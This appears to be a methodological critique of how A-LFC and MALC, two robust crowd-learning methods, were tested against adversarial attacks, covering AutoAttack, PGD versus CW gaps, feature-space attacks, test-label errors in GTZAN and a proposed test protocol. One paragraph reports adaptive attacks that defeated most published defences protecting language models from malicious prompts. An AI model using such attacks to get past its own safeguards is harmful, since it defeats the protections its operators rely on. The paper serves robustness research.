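Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning by hand. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these maximises cross-entropy and the other maximises

−(Zₜ − maxₖ≠ₜ Zₖ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores cannot hide the gradient. The ratio needs at least three classes, so anyone testing on the two-class Sentiment dataset would have to replace it.

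The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It follows the gradient of a difference between the network's outputs for two classes, instead of the gradient of the training loss (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023, *It Is All About Data*). The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square blocks of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. An item counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to cause an error.

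Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. One of the models used MART, the method that MALC adapts, and its robust accuracy fell from 65.0% to 56.3%.

Testing some defences requires an adaptive attack, one designed by somebody who knows how the defence works. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences this way in 2020, although most of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to protect language models against malicious prompts. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in most of the original tests were near zero. For image classifiers, the RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack and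 lowers a model's score if another attack does better.

The trials of A-LFC and MALC fall short of this standard. Chen and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, CW and MIM, and Wang, Ma and colleagues list the same four attacks in *Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers*. The PGD test in both papers takes ten steps, the same number as A-LFC's training attack.

An adaptive attack on either method would be fairly simple, because both classify new inputs with an ordinary network and don't use the workers' confusion matrices. The tester needs to compute gradients on that network, which for the Crowd Layer means removing the extra layer first, as the instructions in fmpr's *CrowdLayer* repository do before making predictions. With the layer still attached, the attack would target the predicted labels of individual workers. Chen and colleagues trained with 50% dropout, which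 switches off a random half of the hidden units at each update. If a tester left dropout on during an attack, every gradient would come from a different random network, and the steps would partly cancel out.

### The gap between PGD and CW

On the music dataset, A-LFC's accuracy was 53.60% under PGD and 19.83% under CW. If both attacks used the same perturbation budget, its robust accuracy within that budget is at most 19.83%. It could be lower, because PGD may cause errors on some songs that CW does not.

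A-LFC's average of 45.27% over the four attacks would then greatly overstate its robustness. The average describes an attacker who picks one of the four at random and never checks whether the attack worked, but a white-box attacker can try all four on every song. Adding weak attacks also raises the average. A fifth attack that left accuracy at 60% would raise A-LFC's average to 48.2%, level with MALC's average over the original four.

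Under the CW attack alone, A-LFC is still far ahead of the network trained on majority votes, which scored 1.93%. A-LFC leads the best version of the Crowd Layer by 6.03 points, compared with 7.90 points on the four-attack average. MALC's robust accuracy is at most 21.33%.

A gap of nearly 34 points between PGD and CW is suspiciously large. Part of it could come from PGD's cross-entropy loss, whose gradient pushes a song towards all nine wrong genres at once, in proportion to their probabilities. CW pushes it towards only the most probable wrong genre, which is more efficient when the others lie in different directions. But this difference alone would rarely explain so large a gap, since even the full AutoAttack suite lowered MART's score by less than nine points.

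Masked gradients are another possibility. AggNet's accuracy was 40.80% under single-step FGSM, 40.87% under PGD and 42.93% under MIM. MIM takes repeated steps, which should do at least as much damage as a single step, yet it left about 32 more correct answers per 1,500 than FGSM. MIM was therefore weaker than it should have been, at least against AggNet. A poor step size could explain this just as well as masked gradients.

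The most likely explanation may be that CW had a larger budget. The network trained on majority votes had no defence, and its score also dropped by 36 points, from 38.00% under PGD to 1.93% under CW. CW normally minimises a Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues imposed a common perturbation scale on it, but do not state which norm they used, how many steps CW took, the value of its constant c or how they enforced the limit. They might have clipped each feature's change to ε, rejected any change that was too large, or run PGD on CW's objective.

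The choice between a Euclidean limit and an L∞ limit matters because they allow different changes. Moving all 124 music features by ε produces a change of Euclidean length ε√124, or about 11.1ε. An attack with a Euclidean limit of that size could change a single feature by about 11 times as much as PGD can under an L∞ limit of ε. Wang and colleagues do not state a limit in their abstract. A-LFC's CW score is also the only one in their table that is inconsistent with five runs on 300 songs. It may contain a misprint or come from a different number of runs.

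Running PGD on CW's objective, under the same L∞ budget as the other attacks, could settle most of this. If A-LFC's accuracy dropped to around 20%, the cross-entropy version of PGD was too weak. If it stayed near 50%, CW probably had a larger budget, and its scores should not be averaged with those from the other attacks.

### Changing features instead of photographs or sound

The attacks on the image and music data seem to change VGG's outputs and the 124 acoustic features, not the pixels or the sound. Chen and colleagues describe their LabelMe data as already processed by VGG, as in the work of Rodrigues and Pereira, who used the VGG-16 version. The copy of the A-LFC repository by yangyongqiang contains no code that would confirm what the attacks changed. The budget of 8/255 therefore apparently does not correspond to shifting each pixel by eight brightness steps. Chen and colleagues do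 not explain how they turned the Sentiment reviews into numbers, and adding 0.01 to such a number does not correspond to any particular edit of a sentence.

A small change to a photograph can exceed the feature budget because each layer of VGG adds up many inputs. Take a filter that combines 27 pixel values, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, with weights of 0.2 or −0.2. If an attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the output, the output grows by

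27 × 0.2 × 8/255 ≈ 0.17

which is 5.4 times the budget. Three layers with the same amplification could multiply the change by up to 157, and VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. Real attacks achieve less, because one change to the image cannot push every filter in its best direction. Even so, a classifier that withstood every change of 8/255 to its features could fail when the pixels moved by much less.

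Feature attacks can also be too strong, because they change each feature independently and can reach combinations that no photograph would produce. The same problem applies to audio, where many features come from the same short stretches of sound, so an edit that changes one will usually change others. A score under a feature attack is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to changes in the pixels or the recording.

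The size of the budget is also hard to interpret. It is about 3% of the range for pixels between 0 and 1, but VGG's outputs have no fixed upper limit, and acoustic features can have very different units. A change of 0.03 is negligible for a frequency of 2,000 hertz but noticeable for a feature between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues do not report whether they rescaled the features. Their tests do show how the small networks respond to changes in their direct inputs, which would matter if an attacker could submit features to the classifier.

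### A black-box test with one substitute

Chen and colleagues generated all their black-box attacks with one small substitute network trained on majority votes, and the attacker never queried the target. Xiong and colleagues would probably call this a grey-box attack, their term for an attack by someone with partial information, such as the source of the training data.

A classifier can seem robust to an attack computed on another classifier only because the two rely on different features. Suppose one classifier relies entirely on feature 1 and another entirely on feature 2, and each errs if its feature changes by 0.01. An FGSM attack computed on the first classifier changes only feature 1, because the gradient for feature 2 is zero. The second classifier's answers therefore stay the same, although it is just as fragile as the first.

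The substitute in the 2022 trials most resembles the target trained on majority votes. Both learned from the same kind of labels through ordinary training, and they differ mainly in size. A-LFC's adversarial training probably makes it less like the substitute, which could account for some of its 11.34% lead over the Crowd Layer, rather than greater robustness.

The curves also suggest that some of the transferred attacks were weak. On LabelMe, accuracy under the transferred CW attack stayed at around 50% or higher, while the other three attacks cut some networks' accuracy to about 20%. CW searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute, so its examples lie just across the substitute's class boundary. The attack fails on a network whose boundary is even slightly further away.

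A query-based attack such as Square Attack would be a useful addition. It needs only the target's output scores and usually makes thousands of queries. For the songs, it would have to change random groups of features instead of square blocks, because each song is a list of 124 measurements. An attacker who can query the model's scores many times could do much better than one who relies on a single substitute model. This possibility weakens Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the higher accuracy in their black-box tests is promising for applications that hide the model from attackers.

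### How precise are scores from 300 songs?

If a classifier gets a share a of N independent test items right, the standard error of its score is

√(a(1 − a)/N)

A score of 57% on 300 songs has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 51% to 63%. For scores near 50%, the standard error would be 1.2 points on LabelMe's 1,688 test photographs and 0.7 points on the Sentiment test set. The only scores in the MALC abstract are from the song dataset, which gives the least precise estimates of the three.

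Training the networks more times would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test songs, because every run uses the same ones. It would only average out differences between runs, which for Rodrigues and Pereira were about one point of clean accuracy on LabelMe.

A paired comparison can be more precise because it removes the songs that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Sturm (2013) describes an exact test of this kind in *The GTZAN dataset*. If the classifiers are equally good, each should be right on about half of the songs that only one of them gets right, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

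Under PGD, MALC leads A-LFC by 57.00% to 53.60%, or about ten songs. Suppose only one of the two was right on 20 songs, and it was MALC on 15 of them. If the methods were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.04. For 35 out of 60, it would be 0.25. Only the first split would be reasonable evidence that MALC is better, and the published averages don't show how many songs only one method got right.

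### Wrong labels and repeated songs in the test data

Even the "true" labels of the songs contain errors. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) links the music dataset to GTZAN, the collection of 1,000 excerpts that Sturm audited. Sturm compared the tags that listeners gave each song or artist on last.fm with the most common tags in its genre. He counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its tags fitted its own genre very poorly or another genre too well.

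By this test, 93 of the 1,000 excerpts in GTZAN have the wrong label. At that rate, about 28 of the 300 test songs would be mislabelled. Tags are opinions, so some of the 93 are debatable. A clearer case is "Patches" by Clarence Carter, a country-soul song that is labelled disco. Sturm estimates that a perfect classifier would score only about 94.5% on GTZAN.

Under attack, a mislabelled test song will usually count as a failure. If the classifier recognises the song's real genre, it is marked wrong even before the attack. If it gives the test label, the attacker only has to push the song towards its real genre. If 28 such songs count as failures for both methods, then on the remaining 272, MALC's PGD score would rise from 57.00% to 62.9% and A-LFC's from 53.60% to 59.1%, so the gap between them would hardly change.

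Errors in the test labels could affect the comparison more if they fell on the kinds of songs where workers often disagree with the labels. Chu and colleagues counted 63.6% of the workers on this dataset as mistaking metal for rock. But Sturm found that about ten of the 100 metal excerpts have tags that fit rock better, so some of these workers may have been right. A method that learned from these workers would lose points on similar test songs, while one that corrected their supposed mistakes would gain points.

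The tester could relabel the songs or adjust the scores. *On truthing issues in supervised classification* applies estimation theory to testing with noisy labels when the probabilities of the labelling errors are known. In the simplest case, with two classes and 5% of test labels wrong at random, a classifier that is right 80% of the time appears to score

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%

This adjustment would not work for the metal and rock songs, where the errors depend on the music. It also applies only to clean accuracy, because an attack can exploit a wrong label.

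Repeated songs cause a different problem. Sturm found 50 exact repetitions in GTZAN and another 21 excerpts that repeat a recording. The music dataset is split randomly into 700 training and 300 test songs, so if a test song has one copy, there is a 70% chance that the copy is in the training set. Adversarial training then prepares the network for attacks on that song, so resisting them is little evidence that the network would resist attacks on new music.

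Many excerpts also share an artist. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley. When Sturm put all of an artist's songs in either the training set or the test set, the accuracy of five genre classifiers fell by 7 to 25 points. The classifier that had ranked second no longer did significantly better than two much simpler ones. None of these tests involved an attack, but they show that the ranking of methods on this collection can depend on how the songs are split. Songs by one artist also tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error of 2.9 points is probably too small.

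### A protocol for a sound test

A test that avoided these problems could proceed as follows.

1. Use the LabelMe photographs for the main comparison and attack their pixels. This means computing gradients through VGG-16 as well as the small network. Report results for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps. The training attacks should change pixels too, which costs more because the researcher can no longer compute VGG's outputs once and store them.

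2. Compare A-LFC and MALC with adversarial training on majority-vote and Dawid–Skene labels. Give every method the same network and training budget, and choose settings on photographs outside the test set.

3. Run AutoAttack on every network. Add PGD on CW's objective, with at least 100 steps and ten random starts, aiming at each wrong class in turn. Also transfer adversarial examples from every other network in the comparison. Count a photograph as correct only if it survives all of these attacks, and publish clean accuracy alongside the result.

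4. Check the attacks themselves. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and adding more steps should eventually stop lowering the score. With pixels between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey. The classifier must give all of these the same answer, so a strong attack should bring its accuracy down to the share of one class or lower.

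5. Use the songs as a second test, with corrected labels. Crowd labels exist only for the 700 training songs, so the researcher would have to choose some artists for testing and remove their songs from the training set. The network has just 124 inputs and 128 hidden units, which makes it possible to calculate its robustness to feature changes exactly. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of units the network is linear. A mixed-integer program can search these patterns for an adversarial example and prove when none exists. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake have used this approach on networks for MNIST.

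6. Train each method at least ten times and publish the result for every test item. Average each item's results over the runs, then resample the items to get an interval for the difference between two methods. For the songs, resample whole artists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 2.91 points between two trained networks, a paired test needs about 920 items if they disagree on 10% of them, and about 1,850 if they disagree on 20%. LabelMe's 1,688 test photographs would be enough in the first case and slightly too few in the second.
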